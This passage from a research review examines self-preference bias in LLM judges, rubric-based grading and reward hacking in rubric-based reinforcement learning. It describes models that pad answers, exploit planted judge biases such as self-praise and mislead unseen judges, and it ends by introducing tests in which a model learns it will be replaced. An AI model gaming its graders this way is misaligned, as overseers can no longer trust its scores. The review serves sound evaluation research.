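The score depended heavily on how the student was trained. It was 23.6% after supervised fine-tuning on answers the teacher had written, but only 5.2% when the teacher chose between pairs of answers and the student learned from those choices through direct preference optimisation. The students in the second version had first been trained on human-written examples, so the teacher's role may not explain the whole difference. Still, the results suggest that a shared model adds more bias when it writes the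 data than when it selects it. A developer choosing a judge for the finished model therefore has more reason to avoid one related to the generator than one related to the filter.

#### Style, content and human labels

The judges did no better than guessing when asked to identify their own students' answers, but a small classifier trained for the purpose picked the correct teacher out of three 82% of the time. Students' answers therefore contain detectable traces of their teacher, and these seem to affect the judge's decisions even though the judge can't identify their source.

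Some of that mark is superficial. Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove stylistic habits while keeping the meaning. The leakage score dropped from 17.5% to 9.0% for GPT and Gemini, but only from 18.8% to 14.6% for Llama and Gemini. The remaining leakage could come from style that survived the rewriting or from a shared view of what makes a good answer. A shared view would matter more in a spec pipeline, because it would include views about what the rules allow.

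The leakage score doesn't show which of two disagreeing judges is right. Li and colleagues therefore used pairs of answers that people had already compared, where one answer came from a "student" model trained on GPT-4's output, such as Vicuna. They measured how often GPT-4 chose the student's answer when people had preferred the other one, then subtracted the rate of the opposite mistake. A fair judge would score about zero. GPT-4 scored 17.8, so here the bias appears when measured against human judgments.

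Most of the remedies they tried did little. Having the judge reason step by step reduced the figure to 15.6, but changing its instructions, paraphrasing the answers and one form of automatic calibration all made it slightly worse. Only contextual calibration, which adjusts the judge's scores using a held-out set of examples, worked well, reducing the figure to 7.3.

None of the teachers or judges worked from a spec, so the experiment isolates the effect of a shared model when the standard is vague, which is probably when that effect is largest. Li and colleagues found the least leakage on mathematical questions and more on open-ended ones such as writing. A spec with clear rules might bring leakage on its prompts closer to the level found on mathematical questions.

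### Self-preference with a rubric

A rubric breaks a judgment into yes-or-no questions, which should leave less room for a judge's tastes. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with 12 models that served as both writers and judges. They looked at criteria that an answer fails, and counted how often a judge marks them as met. If $O(J, G)$ is that rate for judge $J$ and writer $G$, the self-preference ratio is

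$$\frac{O(J, J)}{\text{average of } O(J, G) \text{ over writers } G \text{ from other families}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the judge is as likely to overlook its own failures as those of unrelated models, however lenient it is in general. A ratio of 1.5 means it is 50% more likely to overlook its own failures than theirs.

Two of the three benchmarks have criteria that a program can check. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as using no commas. For LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, each criterion was a unit test the code should pass. The third, HealthBench, has 5,000 medical conversations and more than 48,000 criteria written by people, many of which take judgment to check. The table shows the ratios for seven of the judges.

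| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.15 | 1.71 | 0.90 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.03 | 1.54 | 1.16 |

On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but only two of those results were statistically clear. The writer and the judge are given the same plain instruction, so when a judge misses forbidden commas in its own output more often than in another model's, the wording of the rule can't be the reason. A clear shared text evidently doesn't remove the effect of a shared model, although on IFEval the remaining effect is small for most judges.

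GPT-5 had a ratio of 20 on the programming problems, but it was also the most accurate judge there, with 97% of its verdicts correct. Ratios get very large when a judge makes few mistakes about other models. A judge that overlooks 0.5% of other models' failures and 10% of its own has a ratio of 20, while one that overlooks 50% and 60% has a ratio of 1.2, even though the gap in percentage points is about the same.

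Another possible explanation is that GPT-5 is good at programming, so its failures are subtle and any judge would miss them. Pombal and colleagues checked this by comparing answers that the 12 judges had found about equally hard to grade. In the three harder groups, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15. The ratio for gpt-oss-120B fell from 6 to about 1 in the hardest group and 2 in the next, so difficulty seems to explain much more of its apparent self-preference than of GPT-5's.

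Pombal and colleagues also calculated how many points a judge's verdicts added to each model's HealthBench score, after adjusting for the judge's general leniency. Gemma 3 4B gave itself almost 11 extra points out of 100, and GPT-5 gave itself between 4 and 5. The reference was a majority vote of five large models, not of doctors. One of the five was gpt-oss-120B, which is also an OpenAI model, so the panel may have shared some of GPT-5's preferences. When they left OpenAI's models out of the reference, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to about 1.7.

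On HealthBench, the Llama judges and Claude Haiku were harder on their own failures than on other models', but they favoured themselves on the programming problems. A developer therefore can't use a single figure for a judge's self-preference to correct every score. The developer would need to measure it on the kind of prompt their own spec covers. Even within HealthBench, self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on those about accuracy.

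#### How much a panel helps

Pombal and colleagues also had five judges from different companies vote on each criterion. On the programming problems, the ratio for GPT-5's answers fell from 20 with GPT-5 judging alone to 4.2 with the panel, and the ratio for Claude Sonnet's answers fell from 1.8 to 1.3. On IFEval, most of the reductions were too small to distinguish from chance. The quality of the judges on a panel mattered more than the number of companies they came from.

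Voting works best when judges make different mistakes, but these judges made some of the same ones. The right verdict was always "not met" on criteria that every writer failed, so any agreement beyond chance had to come from judges wrongly passing the same failures. The five largest judges agreed beyond chance on these criteria in both benchmarks with checkable answers. They shared these errors even though the rules were objective, and a misleading spec would add more.

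#### Uncertainty that looks like self-preference

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that earlier experiments counted confusion as bias. If a judge has answered a question wrongly, the question is probably hard for it. It may then vote almost at random when comparing its wrong answer with a right one, and every vote for its own answer looks like self-preference.

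Roytburg and colleagues tested whether a judge favours itself by replacing its wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge votes for the replacement just as often, it isn't favouring itself. On one set of open-ended prompts, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own inferior answers 39.1% of the time, but subtracting its votes for the replacements left only 6.8 percentage points. Across their reproductions of four earlier studies, the judge's uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

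This is a serious objection to much of the older evidence, which came from judges choosing between two answers. It is less damaging to the rubric results, because the denominator in Pombal and colleagues' ratio already consists of mistakes about other models' failures. The comparison at equal difficulty weakens the objection further. Li and colleagues' main score is also less exposed to it, because a judge that votes at random pulls both students towards 50%, which on its own gives no advantage to the judge's student.

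### One model and one rubric in both roles

These experiments vary the judge's relation to the writer while keeping the criteria the same. Lee and colleagues' study of generative-evaluative agreement comes closer to a spec pipeline, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 both wrote the imaginary students' code and scored it, and a single set of skills defined both tasks.

The overall correlation between assigned and scored levels was 0.698 across 7,788 pairs, but it varied widely between skills. Ten of the 23 skills tested had correlations above 0.7, mostly those with an unmistakable sign in the code, such as raising an exception when something goes wrong. Four design skills had essentially no agreement. The correlation was −0.03 for polymorphism, which means writing code that handles different kinds of object through the same commands. For another of the four, the scorer gave nearly the same mark whatever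 the assigned level.

The contrast supports detailed rubrics. A criterion that names something visible gives the writer a definite thing to include or leave out, and the scorer the same thing to look for. Lee and colleagues also cite an experiment by Xuansheng Wu and colleagues (2024), in which a model's scoring accuracy rose from 34.8% with no rubric to 50.4% with a human-written one. A spec that requires the model to "name the office that handles the request and the documents it needs" would probably produce better agreement than one that asks for "a lawful alternative".

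But the four design skills were in the same rubric, and the same model handled them in both roles, so sharing the document was not enough to make the two roles agree. The study also can't show that more detail would have fixed those skills, because the researchers didn't compare a detailed rubric with a loose one on the same task. Polymorphism may be harder to fake at a beginner's level and harder to grade, however carefully the rubric describes it.

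The two roles also received somewhat different texts. The scorer received the full rubric with its scoring guidance, while the writer received only a level and a short description for each skill. In deliberative alignment the generator and the judge both receive the spec, so they might agree more often, but that wouldn't necessarily be a good sign. Lee and colleagues could notice when the two roles disagreed with the request because they knew what level they had asked for. A developer who sees only that the judge rates the generator's answers highly has no such reference.

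Comparing two models gives some idea of how much the bias depends on the model. Lee and colleagues repeated the whole exercise with Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, using the same rubric and the same imaginary students. The overall correlation fell to 0.447, and the average overrating rose about fivefold, from 0.06 to 0.31.

### Experiments that change the text

A few studies instead change the criteria and keep the judge the same. In Lin (2026), *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, six inexpensive OpenAI and Anthropic models answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams and graded one another. With full rubrics, the choice of judge explained only 0.2% of the variation in scores, and judges showed no sign of favouring answers from their own company's models.

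Lin then removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions. Removing the detailed criteria but keeping the official answer made no measurable difference. Removing the official answer as well cut the reliability of the grades from 0.888 to 0.628, where 1 would mean that the choice of judge makes no difference. Scores also rose by 7.4% of full marks. Grading worsened most on questions where a judge could only check responses against the official answer, and only slightly on a mathematics question that the judge could solve itself.

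This is the clearest evidence that the text can change how generous a judge is, but specs rarely contain anything like an official answer. OpenAI's rubric for HaikuBot comes close, since anything but a single haiku fails. When a spec calls for "a lawful alternative", the judge has a criterion but no official answer to compare against. Lin's finding that judges hardly differed may therefore not apply to the parts of a spec that require judgment. Even with full rubrics, the judges barely distinguished between the essays, and without human markers Lin couldn't tell whether the essays really were equally good.

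Who writes the criteria also matters. *RubricBench* (2026) kept the judging model fixed and compared model-generated criteria with human-written ones. Gemini 3 Flash was right about 57% of the time with generated criteria, and generating more of them hardly helped. It reached 75.4% with two human criteria and 85.3% with eight. One automatic method recovered only about 40% of the requirements that people had listed, so a judge that applied its criteria faithfully would still miss most of those requirements.

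The same model can write different rubrics for the same task. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 independently wrote three rubrics for each of a set of programming tasks. The rubrics were similar in length and in how they weighted different qualities, and overall they distinguished good work from bad about equally well. On individual tasks, though, their criteria differed enough to change scores and rankings.

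Chang and colleagues found much more stable results with EigenBench. Five model-written wordings of one constitution gave nearly the same rankings, and the model that had helped to write the constitution gained no advantage. This is only partly reassuring, because the constitutions described broad qualities such as kindness, and because a ranking can stay the same while every score goes up.

In all of these studies the new text reached only the judge. The table sets out what each design can separate.

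| Study | What changes | What stays the same | Whether a spec guided the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | The judge's relation to the generator | A general request for the better answer | No |
| Pombal and colleagues | Whether the judge wrote the answer | The criteria | No |
| Lee and colleagues | The model in both roles, in one comparison | The rubric | No training |
| Lin | How much of the rubric the judge sees | The judges and answers | No |
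| *RubricBench* | Who wrote the criteria | The judge | No |
| Chang and colleagues | The wording of the constitution | The models | No |

*Side Effects of Character Training* varied the text used for both generation and grading, but its 11 constitutions describe different traits. A model trained on humour should score better for humour than for sarcasm, so a higher score on its own constitution partly reflects successful training. To test whether a shared text inflates scores, researchers would need two specifications written by different people from the same intentions, with the same models generating and judging throughout. No published study appears to have done this.

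The audit by Ahmed and colleagues provides indirect evidence, because it graded models on other developers' specs as well as their own developer's. If training on a spec gave a model a large advantage on that text, OpenAI's models should have come first on OpenAI's Model Spec. Anthropic's models complied with it more often overall, while OpenAI's did better on particular rules, such as the one-sentence refusal. This suggests that training on a spec gives an advantage only on rules peculiar to that document. The evidence is weak, though, because the models' training texts are unknown and GPT-4.1's answers partly determined which prompts were chosen.

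### OpenAI's Model Spec Evals

In the test suite that Guo and Wolfe introduced in March 2026, generation and grading share both a text and a model. The suite's 596 prompts cover 225 clauses of the Model Spec. GPT-5 helped write the prompts and rubrics, and at least one researcher then reviewed each of them. GPT-5 Thinking, the grader, gives each answer five scores from 1 to 7, and the answer counts as compliant if the median is at least 6.

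| Model | Compliance |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking (also the grader) | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

GPT-5 Thinking, the grader, came first, two points ahead of GPT-5.4 Thinking, a later model in the same line. We would expect this if GPT-5 Thinking favours its own answers. On HealthBench, GPT-5 inflated its own score by more than four points relative to other models' scores. If it inflated its score by as much here and did not inflate GPT-5.4 Thinking's, GPT-5.4 Thinking would have come first without the bias. But it may have inflated both scores, since Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 was also more likely to overlook the failures of related models.

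The result is equally compatible with a fair grader. The two-point gap is about 12 answers out of 596 and could easily be noise, since the standard error of the difference is about 1.9 points if the two models' results are treated as independent. A later model isn't necessarily more compliant, because OpenAI may have concentrated on other improvements. A capable model may also give itself the highest mark because it did the best work. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) compared judges' preferences with objectively correct answers and found that stronger models favoured themselves more, but that much of this was justified. Harmful self-preference persisted mainly on questions where the judge itself had done badly.

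OpenAI compared rubric grades with human labels on hypothetical answers. This is a good way to find a faulty rubric, but it can't show whether GPT-5 Thinking grades answers in its own style more leniently. To test that, someone would have to label real answers from GPT-5 Thinking and the other models, then compare the grader's errors on each model's answers.

The rubrics probably do limit the problem. Many of the prompts are simple, and a rubric like HaikuBot's leaves little to the grader's taste. Self-preference could affect scores most in the sections on tone, sensitive topics and the quality of the work, where a rubric can't list every acceptable answer. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute percentages too seriously, because the prompts aren't weighted by importance or by how often such cases come up. They recommend comparing models within each section of the spec. If the grader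 does favour its own answers, that bias would affect those comparisons too, probably by different amounts in different sections.

OpenAI has released the suite, so outsiders could have GPT-5.4 Thinking and another company's model regrade the same answers. If each grader ranked its own answers first, the bias would likely come from a shared model. Regrading wouldn't reveal mistakes in the Model Spec, since every grader would use the same text.

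## Whether gains survive a different grader

Several teams have trained a model against a rubric and then had a different grader score the result. Some kept the rubric and changed the judge, others changed or removed the rubric, and OpenAI used people who had not read its policy. Gains usually shrank under a new judge, and in medicine they reversed when the judges no longer had the training rubric. Gains held up in two cases, one involving search queries and the other unsafe requests.

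Most of these experiments used the rubric to supply the reward for reinforcement learning but never put it in a generator's prompt, so they test only part of how deliberative alignment uses a spec.

### The same rubric with new judges

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions. Each question had its own rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that a training judge marked as met. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, judged two runs, and the stronger gpt-oss-120B judged the other two. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same answers with the same rubrics. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while gpt-oss-120B agreed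 on 92% in both subjects.

The researchers were looking for reward hacking, which is when a model earns more reward without getting better at what the reward was meant to encourage. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and worked out how many of them the whole panel rejected. Let $N_k$ be 1 if criterion $k$ is newly credited, $J_k$ be 1 if all three panel members reject it, and $w_k$ be its weight. Then

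$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Using a larger model didn't help. Versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as judge, also started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points. The panel scored their answers higher overall, but the false share of each new gain grew just as fast.

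These rates cover only new credit, so they don't mean that two-thirds of the medical model's total score was false. The panel's score for the 7-billion-parameter model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge rose from 0.246 to 0.379 in the first 250 steps, then fell to 0.360 by step 450. That left about 85% of the peak gain, while the training judge's score kept rising. HealthBench scores followed a similar path, rising from 0.214 to 0.293 and then falling to 0.277. With gpt-oss-120B as the training judge, they reached 0.316 and stayed there.

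The researchers sorted 53,447 false credits from all four runs by cause. In 36% of them, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In another 35%, it inferred something the answer never said, and in 29% it matched the topic but missed the precise claim. With the account-security spec, a judge would make the first type of mistake if it passed a refusal that was kind but offered no lawful alternative. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as gpt-oss-120B, but the three causes accounted for nearly the same share of each judge's errors, so a developer who changes judges may see fewer mistakes but still see the same types.

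Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel's verdicts with those of medical and science experts, using a score that averages how well a grader identifies passes and failures. The panel members and gpt-oss-120B scored between 79 and 81 out of 100, and GPT-4o-mini scored about 75. The small gap in the gpt-oss-120B runs therefore reflects agreement between graders of roughly equal quality, which could share some errors. The experts had also labelled answers from GPT-4 models, which nobody had trained to score well with a grader.

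The choice of training judge matters even among capable models. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained one small model with each of five judges and found that the final scores varied substantially. Averaging the judges' marks did no better than using the best judge alone. Giving more weight to confident judges and skipping answers on which the judges strongly disagreed beat each judge used alone on HealthBench and on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

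### Hiding some of the criteria during training

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, studied the same problem on prompts from outside the training set. GPT-4o-mini was again the training judge, which they call the proxy. The "gold" judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much. Every 20 training steps, both judges graded the model's answers to HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult medical prompts, or ResearchQA, a set of research questions.

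The proxy–gold gap is the proxy's score minus the gold judge's score on the same answers. The overclaim fraction is the share of criteria that the proxy marks as met but the gold judge rejects. The two figures were usually close because the proxy rarely rejected a criterion that the gold judge accepted.

The stronger sign of hacking is that the two scores move apart during training, since a gap alone could just mean that one judge is more lenient. With an 8-billion-parameter model on the medical questions, both scores rose until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. After that the gold score fell while the proxy score climbed to 72%, and the gap widened from 29 points to 44. Fixed leniency in either judge can't produce that pattern, but a gold judge whose mistakes change as the model's style changes could, so the researchers don't treat the gold score as the truth.

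Their remedy is to hide a random 30–50% of each rubric's criteria from the reward at every step. All the answers to one prompt face the same reduced rubric, and testing uses the full one. Suppose $u_i$ is how far answer $i$'s weighted total is above the average for its group, and $\delta_{k,i}$ is the part of that lead that comes from criterion $k$, before weighting. If the developer drops each criterion with probability $f$, the lead has

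$$\text{mean } (1-f)\,u_i \quad\text{and}\quad \text{variance } f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_{k,i}^2$$

Suppose two answers each lead by 4 points, one through a single criterion worth 4 and the other through four criteria worth 1 each. With $f = 0.5$, both leads average 2. The first lead has a standard deviation of 2, since it is either 4 or 0, while the second has a standard deviation of 1. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore earns a much less dependable reward than a broadly better answer. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition about why the method works and don't claim to have shown it.

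The table compares ordinary training with training that hides about half the criteria. The figures are percentages, or percentage points for the gap, averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| Subject and model size | Gold score, ordinary / hidden | Proxy–gold gap, ordinary / hidden | Overclaim, ordinary / hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, 1.7B | 16.3 / 16.3 | 50.0 / 52.5 | 57.6 / 55.3 |
| Medical, 4B | 23.2 / 26.2 | 46.9 / 44.4 | 47.1 / 41.2 |
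| Medical, 8B | 28.2 / 30.1 | 40.3 / 38.4 | 40.4 / 37.2 |
| Science, 1.7B | 34.4 / 37.8 | 48.1 / 43.9 | 48.3 / 44.1 |
| Science, 4B | 41.6 / 43.7 | 46.6 / 43.2 | 46.7 / 43.4 |
| Science, 8B | 50.4 / 57.4 | 37.2 / 29.5 | 37.3 / 29.5 |

Hiding criteria slows the decline in gold scores but doesn't stop it. Peak gold scores were about the same with and without hidden criteria. On the science questions, the 8B model then lost 21.5 points from its peak with ordinary training and 16.4 points with half the criteria hidden. A developer who stopped training at the peak would get much of the benefit without hiding any criteria, but finding the peak takes a second judge because the proxy's score never falls.

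The science model's outputs were also more varied when the rubric kept changing. Late in ordinary training, the model filled its answers with repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every answer ran to the length limit. A fixed standard seems to encourage this kind of narrowing even without a filter. However, hiding criteria can't add a requirement that the rubric lacks, and hiding 60% of them on the medical questions gave slightly worse results than hiding none.

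### Judges with planted biases

Real judges have many overlapping biases, so it is hard to tell which one a model has learned to exploit. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by adding a known bias to the judge. Their testbed, CHERRL, adds 0.5 to an ordinary judge's score whenever an answer has a chosen feature. The four features were certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular layout. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on an instruction-following set and on HealthBench, and hacking appeared in six of the eight runs.

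Hacking started between step 68 and step 478, and it started earlier when the favoured feature already went with good answers more often. One measure of this is the odds that a good early answer had the feature, divided by the odds that a poor one did. In the instruction-following runs, this ratio was 1.09 for the favoured words (hacking began at step 116), 0.86 for the layout (step 301) and 0.53 for self-praise (step 478). If a safety judge misreads its specification in a way that favours condolences, a model will probably learn to exploit the error early, because kind refusals are often good answers anyway.

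Hacking lowered scores on independent tests. Training with the unmodified judge raised an instruction-following score from 31.7 to 33.3, while training with the biased judges lowered it to between 23.7 and 27.3. On HealthBench, the unmodified judge raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4. The word bias preserved part of that gain, with a score of 44.4, but the self-praise bias lowered the score to 36.1. A bonus of 0.5 is probably larger than most natural biases, so these losses are better evidence of the mechanism than of the usual size of its effect.

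Grading with a different judge doesn't always expose a learned bias. The model that learned self-praise on the instruction-following set scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, versus 8.5 for the model trained without the bias. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a model learned to score well on the same benchmark by misleading judges it had never trained with.

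### A gain too small to check on 81 prompts

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, trained a small Qwen model with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. The Qwen model's average rubric score on 81 validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, a gain of 0.039 ($p = 0.032$). When GPT-5.4-mini graded new answers from the original and trained models, the gain was 0.023 ($p = 0.243$).

The data can't establish that two-fifths of the improvement was specific to the first judge. The gain was 0.039 under the first judge and 0.023 under the second. From the effect size that Rao and Callison-Burch report, the 95% interval for the second gain runs from roughly −0.016 to 0.062, which includes both zero and the full 0.039. Detecting a true gain of 0.023 80% of the time would take about 460 prompts.

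The first figure was also likely too high. The researchers compared ten versions of the model from training and reported the one that scored best on those same 81 prompts, so its score was probably due partly to luck. The second test used different answers as well as a different judge. Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge both problems. Having the second judge grade the original answers would have removed the second problem with little extra work.

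### A different rubric, or none

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which took no part in the training, to grade its HealthBench answers against two sets of criteria. The score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the detailed criteria for each question, which are the same kind as the training rubrics, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a held-out set of criteria that physicians had agreed on.

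After training, the model's answers were four times as long. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in text. However, cutting the answers by 42% didn't change the physicians' score, so length alone wasn't the cause.

The researchers blame the way the reward adds up criteria. When each criterion earns its own points, a model can miss the crucial one and make up the loss with easy ones. They tested this before any training by editing the original model's answers to 300 cases. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it.

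Grouping the same criteria, with their wording unchanged, recovered about a third of the loss. A group earned its points only if every criterion in it was met. A fuller version, with a condition for failing each group outright, raised the physicians' score to 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1. OpenAI's product reward for GPT-5 gives some of the same protection, but within the helpfulness score a model might still be able to make up for a poor answer with extras.

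#### Judges with no training rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues ran what is probably the closest published test of a shared text. They took the medical model trained with the better judge, gpt-oss-120B, and had the three panel models compare its answers with the original model's, once with the rubrics and once without. The judges chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubrics, but chose the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't. The answers and the judges were the same both times, so the change of instructions must have caused the reversal.

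On a scale from 1 to 7, the judges without rubrics rated the trained model 1.07 points higher on completeness, but 0.85 lower on factual correctness, 2.91 lower on conciseness and 1.02 lower overall. The rubrics help explain this, because about 90% of their weight was on things an answer should contain and less than 9% was on errors or other things to avoid. The model learned to add material, and its answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

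The second test used a short general rubric, so it was not entirely "rubric-free". Its instructions told judges to score completeness, factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety, and to pay special attention to false claims. Those criteria were bound to penalise padding. The result shows that the gain depended on the training text, but it doesn't settle whether that text or the general instructions are closer to what patients need. The two kinds of judging conflicted much less on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the rubrics and put more weight on things to avoid. Among prompts where neither kind of judging produced a tie, the trained model won under the rubrics but lost to the original under the general instructions on 33%, compared with 70% in the main experiment.

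Whether gains survive a different grader also depends on the subject. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges with no rubric compared the trained and untrained models in four subjects. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained model.

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
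| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

With these two models as judges, the gains vanished in medicine and survived completely in writing, though both models may favor the trained model's style. In science, whether the gains survived depended almost entirely on which model was judging. Grading without the rubric removes one source of bias but gives the judge's own preferences, including any self-preference, more influence.

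#### Search queries at Vanguard

Gains did hold in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026), a study from the investment company Vanguard. The researchers trained a small model to rewrite questions as better search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their verdicts, and the researchers turned those explanations into a rubric. The rubric supplied between 15% and 45% of the reward, and the rest depended on whether the search found passages containing the answer.

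A separate model, which the researchers did not train, then answered each question from the retrieved passages. Two judges without the rubric rated those answers from 1 to 10. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the ratings averaged 0.743 for a model trained on search results alone and 0.755 for the best model trained on both search results and the rubric. With more passages per question, the averages were 0.753 and 0.762. At every rubric weight, the two judges agreed on whether adding the rubric raised or lowered the score.

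The gains are only about 0.01, but this test is harder to cheat than it looks. The judges had the correct answer, and they graded text that the trained model hadn't written, so the model could raise its scores only by finding better passages. A safety spec rarely has an outcome this easy to measure; in the widow example, the developer would have to find out whether she got the invoices.

### People who had not read the policy

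Of these tests, only OpenAI's review of safe-completions had people grade the finished models. Yuan and colleagues took 2,000 ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour and had three to five people compare each pair of answers. The reviewers didn't know which model had written which answer. They rated each answer's safety from 0 to 3, and the researchers counted 2 and 3 as safe.

| Comparison | Share of answers rated safe | Share of comparisons won on helpfulness |
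|---|---|---|
| Safe-completion v. refusal training, two matched models | 0.90 v. 0.87 | 0.53 v. 0.30 |
| GPT-5's reasoning version v. o3 | 0.90 v. 0.85 | 0.56 v. 0.32 |

The reviewers' 5-point difference between GPT-5 and o3 is smaller than the autograder's 9 to 10 points on dual-use and malicious prompts. But the reviewers' figure also includes benign prompts and covers only one topic, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the autograder overstated the difference. Both differences were in the same direction. Reviewers were also much more likely to prefer the safe-completion model when they weighed safety and helpfulness together.

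The severity grader, which also worked without the policy, gave a similar result. It rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe biology answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. However, the policy autograder had chosen which answers counted as unsafe, so this check was only partly independent.

This is good evidence that safe-completion training was an improvement. It is weaker evidence about using one spec both to generate and to grade data, because OpenAI had also trained o3 from written policies, and any score inflation shared by both models would cancel out. A model trained on the same prompts without a spec would have been a more informative baseline.

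### When gains survived

A more accurate training judge helped in every comparison that varied the judge. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, replacing GPT-4o-mini with gpt-oss-120B as the training judge reduced the drop in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95, as rated by GPT-5.4 without the rubrics. Quality still fell, so a better judge was not enough when the rubric left out what mattered.

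The gains that held up best came from rewards with a second component that could offset the rubric's faults. Vanguard used search results, and OpenAI used a separate helpfulness score. The clearest failures came from training small models for a long time against lists of things to include, then grading them by a standard that penalised padding. The first two cases are too few to establish a rule, and they differ from the failures in many other ways.

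Safety policies differ from those lists because much of their content is about what to leave out. A short, kind refusal to the widow may be the equivalent of the 10,000-character answer about a feverish baby, and a test designed to catch padding would miss that refusal.

There is a little evidence on the other half of a spec pipeline, putting the text in the generator's prompt. When Mahmoud and colleagues put the medical rubrics in the untrained model's prompt, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.75, about twice what reinforcement learning achieved at its best without the rubric in the prompt. Examples written this way could be good training data. But the comparison overstates how well the method would work with a general spec, because these rubrics often contain the facts that the answer needs and a general spec doesn't.

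Two baselines in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* come closer to training on such examples. One fine-tuned the model on answers released with the rubric collection, without reinforcement learning, and the model scored higher on the physicians' criteria than it had before training. This suggests that optimising against the judge caused the damage, not the medical data. The other trained the model to imitate a version of itself that had the rubric in its prompt, which is close to context distillation. The model's average over seven benchmarks fell from 39.2 to 36.6, although this method had a smaller budget for generating answers than the others.

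Mahmoud and colleagues also tracked this kind of learning without another judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. A smaller difference meant the model had learned more of the rubric. Within each run, this measure correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97, and it peaked within 100 steps of the panel's peak. A developer could use it to decide when to stop training on a spec. It couldn't detect a badly worded clause such as the one on CPR, because a model that had learned the clause completely would get the best possible result.

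## Whether training on a specification carries over to unfamiliar situations

A developer can also test a model in situations that neither the spec nor the training data describes. A model that behaves well there can't be repeating an answer that the training judge approved, so its behaviour is a nearly independent measure of what the spec's writers intended.

Researchers call unfamiliar situations out-of-distribution, and some are much less familiar than others. OpenAI illustrated deliberative alignment with a user who asked for an untraceable way to pay for something and hid the request in a simple letter cipher. The request was unusual only in its form, and the o1 model decoded it, recalled the policy on illicit behaviour and refused. A model faces a different kind of problem if it runs a company's email and discovers that the company plans to replace it. Two studies from May 2026 tested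 models on problems like this.

### Anthropic's blackmail tests

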